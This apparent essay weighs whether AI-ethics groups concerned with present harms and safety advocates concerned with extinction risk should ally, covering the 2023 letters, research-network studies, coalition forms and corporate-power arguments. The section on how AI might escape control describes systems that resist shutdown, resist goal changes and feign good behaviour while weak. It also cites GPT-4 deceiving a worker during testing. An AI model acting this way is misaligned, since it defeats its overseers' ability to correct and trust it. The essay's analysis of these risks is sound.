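# Whether campaigns against present AI harms and campaigns against existential risk from AI should form one coalition

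## The two sets of concerns and how their advocates came apart

Campaigns to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) address two sets of concerns. The first is present harms, meaning the damage that AI and its makers are doing now or will soon do, such as job loss, discrimination, surveillance, harm to children and the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. The second is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Present-harm critics include AI ethics researchers, unions, and civil rights and consumer groups. AI safety advocates, who work mainly to reduce existential risk, come largely from computer science, philosophy and a network of charities that fund research on catastrophes. Both groups want governments to constrain the same handful of companies, but they have spent years criticising each other and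 disagree about whether to join forces.

A well-known case of present harm comes from software that classifies photographed faces as male or female. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such commercial programs. The worst misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than one in a hundred of the lighter-skinned men. The photographs that developers commonly used to check such software showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a company could sell a program without noticing that it worked poorly for darker-skinned people. When a police force or an employer relies on software with faults like these, the errors harm particular people, and someone can name the company responsible.

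The standard illustration of existential risk is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. In it, an AI far more capable than any person has one goal, to produce as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, and they use land, metal and energy that could go into paperclips. So even without any hostility toward people, the AI would produce more paperclips by disabling humanity.

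### How advanced AI might escape control

Safety advocates have a more general argument than the paperclip story. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, sets it out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* in a form that a newcomer can check. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines can surpass people. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if that search had happened upon the upper limit. Engineers should therefore be able to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.
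2. This could happen soon. Once AI systems do AI research as well as people do, each generation of systems can help to build the next, and progress may speed up sharply.
3. A very capable system need not have decent goals. Almost any goal can go with any level of skill, a claim that safety researchers call the orthogonality thesis. Few of the possible goals give any weight to human welfare, and developers have no convincing method for making sure that a system acquires one that does.
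4. Very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever a system pursues, it will get further if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents anyone from changing its goal. The name for this is instrumental convergence.
5. A system in this position does best to behave well while it is weak. Its developers would then see good conduct in their tests, and would learn of the conflict only when they could no longer stop it.

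The system would not need a body, since it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers got it to trick a freelance worker into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

Häggström grants that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but argues that the published support for it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish. Many present-harm critics reject the argument earlier, at its second step, because they regard much of what companies and safety researchers say about AI's abilities as hype. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how likely people think out-of-control AI is as arguably one of the root differences between the two sides. It also lists differences in values, academic culture and how much responsibility each side places on developers. Someone who thinks the chance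 of uncontrollable AI is negligible will see money spent on the risk as wasted, and may doubt the good faith of the people asking for it.

### Two research communities

AI ethics took shape as a field in the 2010s, while banks, employers and courts were starting to rely on algorithms for decisions about people. Its researchers asked who was harmed by these algorithms' errors and who would be held accountable. They drew on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how social arrangements shape machines. This background led them to tend to trace a program's bias to the institutions and history behind its data, and to seek remedies in disclosure, audits, regulation and a say for the people affected. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the AI Now Institute, a research centre on AI's social effects, to November 2017. The field's two main conferences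 both began in 2018.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the present-harms camp's best-known paper, argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Gebru wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Emily Bender. They also warned of the energy such models consume, the prejudices in their training text, and the risk that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned), and the company dismissed Mitchell two months later. Many in the field concluded that AI companies would punish people who documented harm.

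The fear of losing control to machines is older. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The modern field owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field". His readers gathered in online forums and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and called themselves rationalists. Bostrom brought the subject into academia at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in April 2024 after 19 years, and wrote a standard text on it, *Superintelligence* (2014). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by machine-learning researchers, turned the philosophers'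 worries into engineering tasks, such as preventing a system from scoring well on its measured target while failing at what its designers wanted.

Campaigns against existential risk drew much of their money and many of their recruits from effective altruism. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) gives the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism as a research field and social movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that protecting the interests of future generations is a leading moral priority. Extinction would prevent all future lives, of which there could be an enormous number. On this reasoning, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits to people alive today, so someone who starts out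 wanting to do the most good may end up working on superintelligence.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how these circles merged into one community, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through a fund that dissolved later that year, when his exchange went bankrupt. Some critics object to the community's philosophy itself, and some of them trace it to eugenics, a claim *Whose Safety?* repeated in November 2026.

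By 2022, researchers in the two fields had different training, different funders and different places to publish. Ethics researchers had also watched companies penalise their colleagues and then fund work on the safety field's concerns. Safety researchers complained that their critics answered them with insults ("fearmongering", "pseudo-religious") instead of arguments. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from a university post to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in November 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

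### The open break of 2023

Few people outside the two fields knew of the quarrel until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter was broader than its later reputation suggests. It raised propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, and it proposed a regulator, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its first footnote, on risks to society, cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

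Mitchell and her three co-authors did not welcome the citation. She told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The same article reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. On 31 March all four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and named worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it inflates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also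 asked for a say for people the letter had not mentioned, including migrants facing automated border controls and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output.

Their charge was partly too strong. The reply endorsed the proposal to watermark synthetic media and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But the letter did not mention data theft or the treatment of workers who label and filter data. The Future of Life Institute answered the same day, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers were also "deeply concerning", and that the two sets of problems were not mutually exclusive. Within days of the letter, each side had accepted some of the other's points in print, but they still disagreed about whether superhuman AI deserved any place in the argument.

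Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation in the release, but the statement itself did not. Critics focused on present harms already believed that talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms, and the signatories now included the heads of the companies they blamed for them.

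Some observers thought the fight helped the industry. The Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), published a week before the extinction statement, expressed concern that people who should be natural allies were "increasingly at each other's throats". Some groups also cooperated early on. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three US policies to deal with both current and future harms.

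### Whether there was ever one field

Journalists called the quarrel a schism. Bender (2023) objected to the word in a July post, *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, arguing that a schism divides something that was once whole and that the two groups never had been. The history supports her, since Yudkowsky's forums and the scholars of algorithmic bias shared no founders or institutions. If Bender is right, an alliance between the two groups would be new, and its organisers could not rely on old loyalties to hold it together.

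In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far apart the two groups of researchers are today. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords typical of safety research (such as "reward hacking") and 102 typical of ethics research (such as "algorithmic bias"), kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to discard those whose main topic was something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. They then labelled authors by adding up their papers, and included in the network only the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

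| Label | Papers | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of co-authorships stay on one side and about 17% cross the divide. These figures need some care because half the authors in the network count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. Those two percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 17% excludes the people who work on both subjects.

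Other results in the study point to a milder separation than its word "schism" implies. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 23.6% of pairs of authors within safety, 16.9% of pairs across the divide and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Co-authorship is also limited evidence about campaigns, because the safety keywords include ordinary engineering terms such as "testing" and "validation", and many people who publish under them may have no view on extinction.

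A second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared the subject matter of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, using their titles and abstracts. Almost only ethics researchers wrote about algorithmic management at work or data collection without consent, and almost only safety researchers wrote about self-improving systems. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable tests and weak governance. The language of the two sets has grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform.

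### Campaigners who belong to neither field

Bristow and colleagues call the two camps stereotypes and list questions on which opinion does not divide along that line, such as whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Most people who now campaign about AI are not researchers, and the stereotypes fit them even less well. An actors' union fights over digital copies of its members, parents organise because a chatbot has harmed a child, and residents oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills. All of them are contesting present harms, but few have read either camp's research, and they have no part in the quarrel of 2023. They can want AI companies restrained without having an opinion on superintelligence.

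Some of these groups have already endorsed a joint statement with safety advocates. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, whose letter had set off the open split, brought a wide range of organisations to New Orleans to agree on a common text. The preamble to its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions, and links it to threats to childhood and to power in unaccountable institutions. The institute's own announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), counts 33 principles and lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Individual endorsers include Bengio and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of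 the AI Now Institute, who in 2023 had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story".

Neither of them had to change their mind about extinction to endorse the declaration. Endorsing it also commits a group to little. It does not oblige a teachers' union to spend its lobbying budget on a treaty about superintelligence, or a safety group to hold out for workplace protections when a legislature offers it only limits on the most powerful models. At the end of 2026, the open questions are whether such groups should form a closer alliance and what each should ask of the others before it does.

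## What joining forces can mean, from a shared vote to a single organisation

AI campaigners use the word "coalition" for very different arrangements. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) uses it for people who signed the same three sentences. The Future of Life Institute applied it to the groups that endorsed its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition has a chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee. Signing three sentences takes a few minutes, while joining a body with its own staff means letting other people decide part of what a group does. Two people can therefore disagree about forming a coalition when one means signing a shared statement and the other means joining an organisation.

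### Five degrees of closeness

The table sets out what partners share at each degree, from the loosest to the closest.

| Degree | Message | Money | Staff | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truce | Separate, without attacks on each other | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Single-purpose alliance | Joint on one bill, vote or statement | Separate, apart from the costs of that effort | Sometimes on loan for that effort | Separate |
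| Shared platform | A joint list of demands | Separate | Separate | Each group ranks the list for itself |
| Standing umbrella body | Joint campaigns beside each member's own | A joint budget beside each member's own | A joint office | Joint for the office, separate for members |
| Merger | Single | Single | Single | Single |

Members of a truce must give up some candour. A researcher who thinks the other side's central claim is false must either keep quiet or criticise the claim without questioning the other side's motives. In September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", the consumer group Public Citizen publicised his warning and added a comment supporting it.

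In a single-purpose alliance, each group gives up bargaining alone over the shared measure. It also takes on some of its partner's reputation, because opponents will ask it about the partner's other views. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA entered such an alliance when it supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models.

Groups that endorse a shared platform, such as the Future of Life Institute's declaration, become answerable for every demand in it, including those they would never have made themselves. They also risk weakening their own demands by placing them among many others.

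Organisations that join a standing umbrella body hand over part of their agenda to it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for instance, has more than 50 member organisations and runs five programmes, including one on coordinating policy. A joint office also needs funding, and its largest funder can gain an influence over it that no signatory has over a list of signatures.

After a merger, a group can no longer leave with its name, staff and donors intact. This makes it very hard to reverse capture, in which newer or larger partners take over a movement's direction and change its aims. The nearest example of a merger in AI is a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, though its members keep their own employers and research programmes.

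### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

The looser arrangements depend on people supporting the same measure for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that judges who disagree about justice manage to decide cases together by agreeing on the result and a modest explanation for it, while leaving the deeper grounds open. Legislators can vote for the same law protecting endangered species in the same way. Some believe that people have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) reduces the method to one step, in which people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular.

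One of his examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how small differences in sentence affected the number of crimes. The commission used the average of the sentences judges had imposed, and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from that average.

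Sunstein separates agreements like this from agreements on a broad principle whose application remains in dispute. Most people favour racial equality, for example, but many of them disagree about affirmative action. When legislators require only that regulation be "reasonable", officials who took no part in the agreement decide what the word means. Groups that endorse a demand for "safe AI" run the same risk, because a regulator or a company will decide what the phrase means.

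Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They proposed it for disputes that nobody will settle soon, on matters that cannot wait, and they identified four areas where researchers worried about the near term and researchers worried about the long term could work together:

- **Publication of AI research.** One group fears that criminals will misuse the results or that vulnerable people will suffer, and the other fears the open development of much more powerful systems.
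- **Military uses of AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together on this for years.
- **Disinformation.** A society that cannot tell what is true will handle both kinds of problem badly.
- **Hidden influence over people's choices.** One group objects to surveillance and manipulation today, and the other fears that a single generation could use the same tools to fix its values permanently.

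Stix and Maas explain how to achieve unity better than they justify it. They assume, without testing it, that a community has much more influence on policy when it is united. Their examples are a public feud that may have weakened nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s, the biologists who agreed on standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975, and the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. All three involved experts advising governments, and three selected cases cannot show how often unity succeeds. Stix and Maas also say that the two communities need not "fully merge". Their argument supports single-purpose alliances but offers little support for an umbrella body.

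### Where such agreements break

Stix and Maas warned that these agreements can be brittle. Because the partners never examined their differences, they may not know which future question will divide them. They might also settle on a policy too early, when further debate would have led both to prefer another. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on vague principles, which postpones the debate without producing a policy.

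The first weakness appears when a law needs revising. Suppose that chemists learn to synthesise every drug that a wild plant could provide. Legislators who protected species for medicine would no longer have a reason to renew the law, while those who believe in duties to nature would have as much reason as before. AI laws will need revising often, because the technology changes quickly. Critics of present harms and safety advocates might both support a law requiring independent tests of new AI models, the critics to detect discrimination and the safety advocates to detect deception or help with building weapons. If the legislature later proposes to save money by testing only the few most powerful models, safety advocates would lose little, but critics of hiring software would lose most of what they wanted, because that software is rarely among the most powerful. The original agreement gives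 the partners no way to decide whether to accept the change.

People's reasons for supporting a bill also determine which parts of it they would give up. Suppose one clause would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who accepts that estimate would value the clause about as much as saving eight million lives, a thousandth of everyone now alive, and more if future generations count. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero would see almost no value in the clause and would trade it for a limit on workplace surveillance. Both could support the whole bill, but they would disagree about what to drop if the legislature would pass only half of it.

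An umbrella body has one budget and has to choose which of its members' goals to fund. A single-purpose alliance may end before it faces that choice, and endorsers of a shared platform can each lobby for the items they prefer. The Sentencing Commission avoided a similar problem by averaging past practice, which a new alliance does not have. Its members would need to agree beforehand on a procedure, such as a vote, a fixed division of the budget or a right to leave.

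Sunstein built his account mainly for courts. Judges can keep quiet about their deepest convictions because their rulings bind people anyway, but campaigners have to persuade volunteers and donors, and strong reasons help them do it. Sunstein himself notes that large theories about what is right played a role in the women's and environmental movements. Partners in a coalition can leave their reasons out of a joint statement, but they still need them in their own campaigns.

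### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared the subject matter of the two research fields, also classified how researchers treat the other field. They used two measures. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. High or low scores on each give four modes:

| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
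|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other side's arguments alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledge the other side and pursue separate agendas | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and look for joint work | High | High | 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count any paper that scores low on both measures. An engineer who writes about faulty sensors without mentioning AI ethics has not refused to engage, so the figure overstates how many researchers are avoiding each other. Confrontation was rare, though ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers were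 more likely to coexist or to bridge.

A language model scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of its decisions. At first they agreed with it only moderately. Where the scores differed, they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores when they found the explanation justified. This raised the agreement to what statisticians call substantial, but it also means the later figure is not fully independent of the model. The researchers checked every paper that the model had first placed in a rare mode, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified even 2% of that large group, it missed more papers than the bridging category contains.

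Their case for bridging comes from a closer reading, also by a language model, of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. In each field, about three-quarters of these papers dealt with whether tests of AI systems support the claims based on them. Ethics researchers pointed to benchmarks that never define what they measure. Safety researchers found that a method for detecting whether a model is truthful might only be detecting the word "not". A joint standard for such tests would help both fields. They could also study conflicts between safeguards, since methods for reducing toxic language in chatbots have sometimes biased the chatbots against marginalised groups. Existing cooperation is mostly about values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems resistant to attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

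The evidence shows that the two fields share problems, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not measure whether working on them together produces better research or laws. They propose bridging only the problems, and leave open whether the two communities or their philosophies can or should be bridged. They acknowledge that funding and lobbying, which they did not study, may be the main causes of confrontation, and that research papers may miss arguments made on social media and web forums. They also concede that bridging could dilute AI governance in some cases and that they may have undervalued the other three modes.

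Their warning that a "forced synthesis" could dilute separate lines of research is an objection to something close to a merger, not to two groups lobbying for the same bill. They criticise compartmentalised coexistence for leaving the hard disagreements unexamined. But they grant that it can hold a broad coalition together and present regulators with a united front, which may be enough for a campaign trying to pass one bill.

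### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began trading. Its signers wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and called on readers to reject its attempt to amass power. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

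The safety advocates who signed included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Mary Rasenberger signed as head of the Authors Guild. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on auditing algorithms for bias, also signed. So did Émile Torres, a persistent critic of the philosophies behind both the race to superintelligence and much of the safety movement, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

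The signers agreed on a description of one company's conduct and on a verdict, but not on whether AI is likely to cause extinction, or on any law. Job losses, discrimination and harm to children do not appear in the text, so the present-harm critics who signed were endorsing a complaint about power and honesty. Even the complaint about "self-serving regulation" covers opposite concerns, since one signer thinks the rules are too weak and another fears they will be too strong. The Center for AI Safety says, in Constantin's account, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) describes Verdon's worry that the company will use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else.

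Dellinger thinks the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, but some people declined. Nathan Lambert, who promotes openly released AI models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong. Hendrycks said that numerous safety groups agreed in private but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or future funding. Only he has reported those conversations, but if he is right, even signing a statement can be risky for a group that depends on Anthropic or its allies.

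The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record. That is weak evidence that the statement failed, because its signers had not asked investors to stay away or legislators to pass anything. In Stix and Maas's terms, they shared a judgement but not a policy. A bill to halt work on self-improving AI would have put Elmore and Verdon on opposite sides.

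## Whether corporate power is the common cause of both dangers

The signers of the November 2026 statement agreed on little besides one company's conduct. But some campaigners believe that present harms and existential risk share a cause, which is the power of a few companies to make dangerous decisions on everyone's behalf. If they are right, present-harm critics and safety advocates are already working on the same problem, and would have a reason to stay together after any single bill passed or failed.

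The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few companies decide which AI systems to build and release. Their decisions affect everyone, and most people never agreed to them.
2. Profit and competition push the companies to accept risks that fall mostly on other people. The owners keep the gains, and a company that slows down loses ground to its rivals.
3. Present harms and existential risk both follow from these decisions.
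4. Checking the companies' power would therefore reduce both, so people who worry about either should join in checking it.

### Who makes the argument

Gideon Futerman, a solar geoengineering researcher, argued to safety advocates in a 2023 essay, "We are fighting a shared battle", that the same few companies cause the harm whether or not superintelligence is close. If AI is only the "stochastic parrot" of the 2021 paper, he argued, the promise of superintelligence brings these companies money and influence while their unreliable products do damage. If superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, he thought campaigners should want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny. He wanted a broad political coalition in which each group could continue its own research, which is closer to a shared platform than to a merger.

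Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a similar convergence in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), with two groups raising complaints about the same laboratories. People who expect AI to be another industrial revolution naturally ask why a small group in one country should control it, while those who think superintelligence may be less than three years away ask why developers who share that belief are still building it.

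*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on the rationalists' main web forum, LessWrong, made the argument again, this time from the political left. The poster managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) places among "AI Populists" and apart from the "AI Safety" faction. The post describes AI regulation as the same kind of fight against corporate power that labour and the populist left have led throughout history. It argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce profits, so campaigners should expect even Anthropic to resist it. Rules against other harms, such as chatbots in schools or uncompensated job losses, would cut profits too, and the post adds that these harms make society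 less resilient to catastrophe.

The point about profits shows that the two groups have a common opponent, which is a weaker claim than that the two dangers have a common cause. Even if every rule that reduces existential risk costs the companies money, many rules that cost them money would not change existential risk. For example, keeping chatbots out of schools would reduce revenue without slowing work on the most powerful models. And some rules that reduce existential risk would benefit the companies. Better protection of AI models against theft guards a company's property as well as the public, and a halt that bound every developer would spare each of them the expense of racing the others.

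The journalist David Sirota (2026) sees a political link between the two dangers. He calls corruption the "real" existential risk, because companies that have bought enough politicians can veto the laws that would keep AI under control. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, put election spending by AI companies and their supporters at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the industry's money did not stop voters from going against it in November 2026. Gage, who counted only money from political committees devoted to AI, found $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed lost, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The companies may still have more influence over legislators, whom they can lobby between elections.

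### The breach of the social contract

Another version of the argument is about legitimacy. Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke justify government as a social contract, in which people accept an authority in return for protection. In Locke's version, they may withdraw their consent from a government that betrays them. A company that builds something it believes could kill everyone exercises a power as great as any government's, but the public has made no such contract with it. On this view, the company wrongs people by imposing the risk, even if the catastrophe never comes, much as a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he misses.

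This version requires less agreement between the partners than the first. Someone fired by an algorithm and someone frightened of extinction can both complain that nobody asked them, without agreeing on how likely extinction is. It is also easy to turn into a slogan. The New York politician Alex Bores used one, *"Give the American people a say in how AI develops"*, in an interview that Gioino (2026) published under that title.

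Consent does not make a technology safe, however. Billions of people cannot each approve it, so in practice consent means a decision by elected representatives, who might vote to build superintelligence as fast as possible. That would meet the demand for a public say without reducing the danger. A vote in the United States would also exclude the roughly 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. Campaigners for a halt face the same difficulty, since a halt could delay medicines for patients who never agreed to wait.

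### Two imaginary developers

Two thought experiments help separate corporate power from the dangers people attribute to it. In one, a public laboratory builds a superintelligence that its scientists cannot control. The laboratory has no shareholders, sells nothing and answers to an elected parliament. In the other, a single company owns a superintelligence that obeys its every instruction.

| Step in the argument | Public laboratory, uncontrollable AI | One company, obedient AI |
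|---|---|---|
| A few companies decide for everyone without consent | False, since parliament approved the work | True to an extreme degree |
| Profit and competition push developers to accept risks | No profit motive, though rivalry between states could have the same effect | Profit may have driven the project, but the owner no longer has serious rivals |
| Both dangers follow | Existential risk follows without corporate power | Job loss, surveillance and domination follow while the AI works as intended |
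| Checking companies reduces both | No effect on the laboratory | Reduces the danger, if anyone still can |

The laboratory shows that humanity could lose control of AI even if no company were involved. The argument Häggström sets out does not depend on who owns the system. If developers have no reliable way to give an AI decent goals, a government ministry's AI is as dangerous as a company's.

The second case shows that solving this technical problem would leave a political one, and might make it worse. A company with perfectly obedient machines would no longer need employees, who can refuse an order or warn the public. If its owners could hold power forever, the rest of humanity would have lost control of its future. That would be an existential catastrophe even if the machines never malfunctioned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers harm from technology that behaves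 as its operators intend, but cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the owners' influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or rivals fail to correct it.

Proponents can reply that a cause need not be the only cause. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, although people who never smoked also get it. The laboratory is imaginary, while the developers closest to superintelligence at the end of 2026 are companies in a race. Futerman also argues that an AI has only the capabilities and power that its developers give it, so the harm would stop if they stopped.

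How much it helps to check the companies depends on who would build superintelligence if they did not. If governments would continue the race at the same speed, it would change little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies gaining power through data and computing capacity, and states gaining it through surveillance and automated administration, with similar results for the individual. The argument is more convincing if it applies to any developer whom nobody can overrule, and Futerman does mention armed forces and governments as well as companies. Even then, it does not cover the laboratory, because a parliament that can overrule its scientists may still trust them when they are wrong.

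### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses the post's point about resilience more fully. It distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one begins with smaller disruptions that weaken societies over the years, until a shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

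Her illustration, set in 2040, combines problems that might each have been manageable alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and constant surveillance discourages dissent. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

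Kasirzadeh's account strengthens the third premise because it includes some present harms in existential risk. A campaigner against disinformation could help prevent a catastrophe without believing that superintelligence is possible. But in her scenario companies share the blame with governments, criminals and terrorists, so checking corporate power would address only part of the problem.

Her argument that the collapse would be permanent is weaker. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic showed how quickly disruption can spread, but the world economy recovered from it.

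Kasirzadeh also does not claim that every present harm has existential implications. Software that misclassifies darker-skinned women is unjust whether or not it makes civilisation more fragile, and its critics may resent having to present it as a step toward extinction. Decisive and accumulative risks also need different remedies. She proposes central controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risks, and a network of bodies monitoring separate sectors for accumulative ones. She would combine the two, but a coalition with limited money would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

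### Losing influence without a takeover

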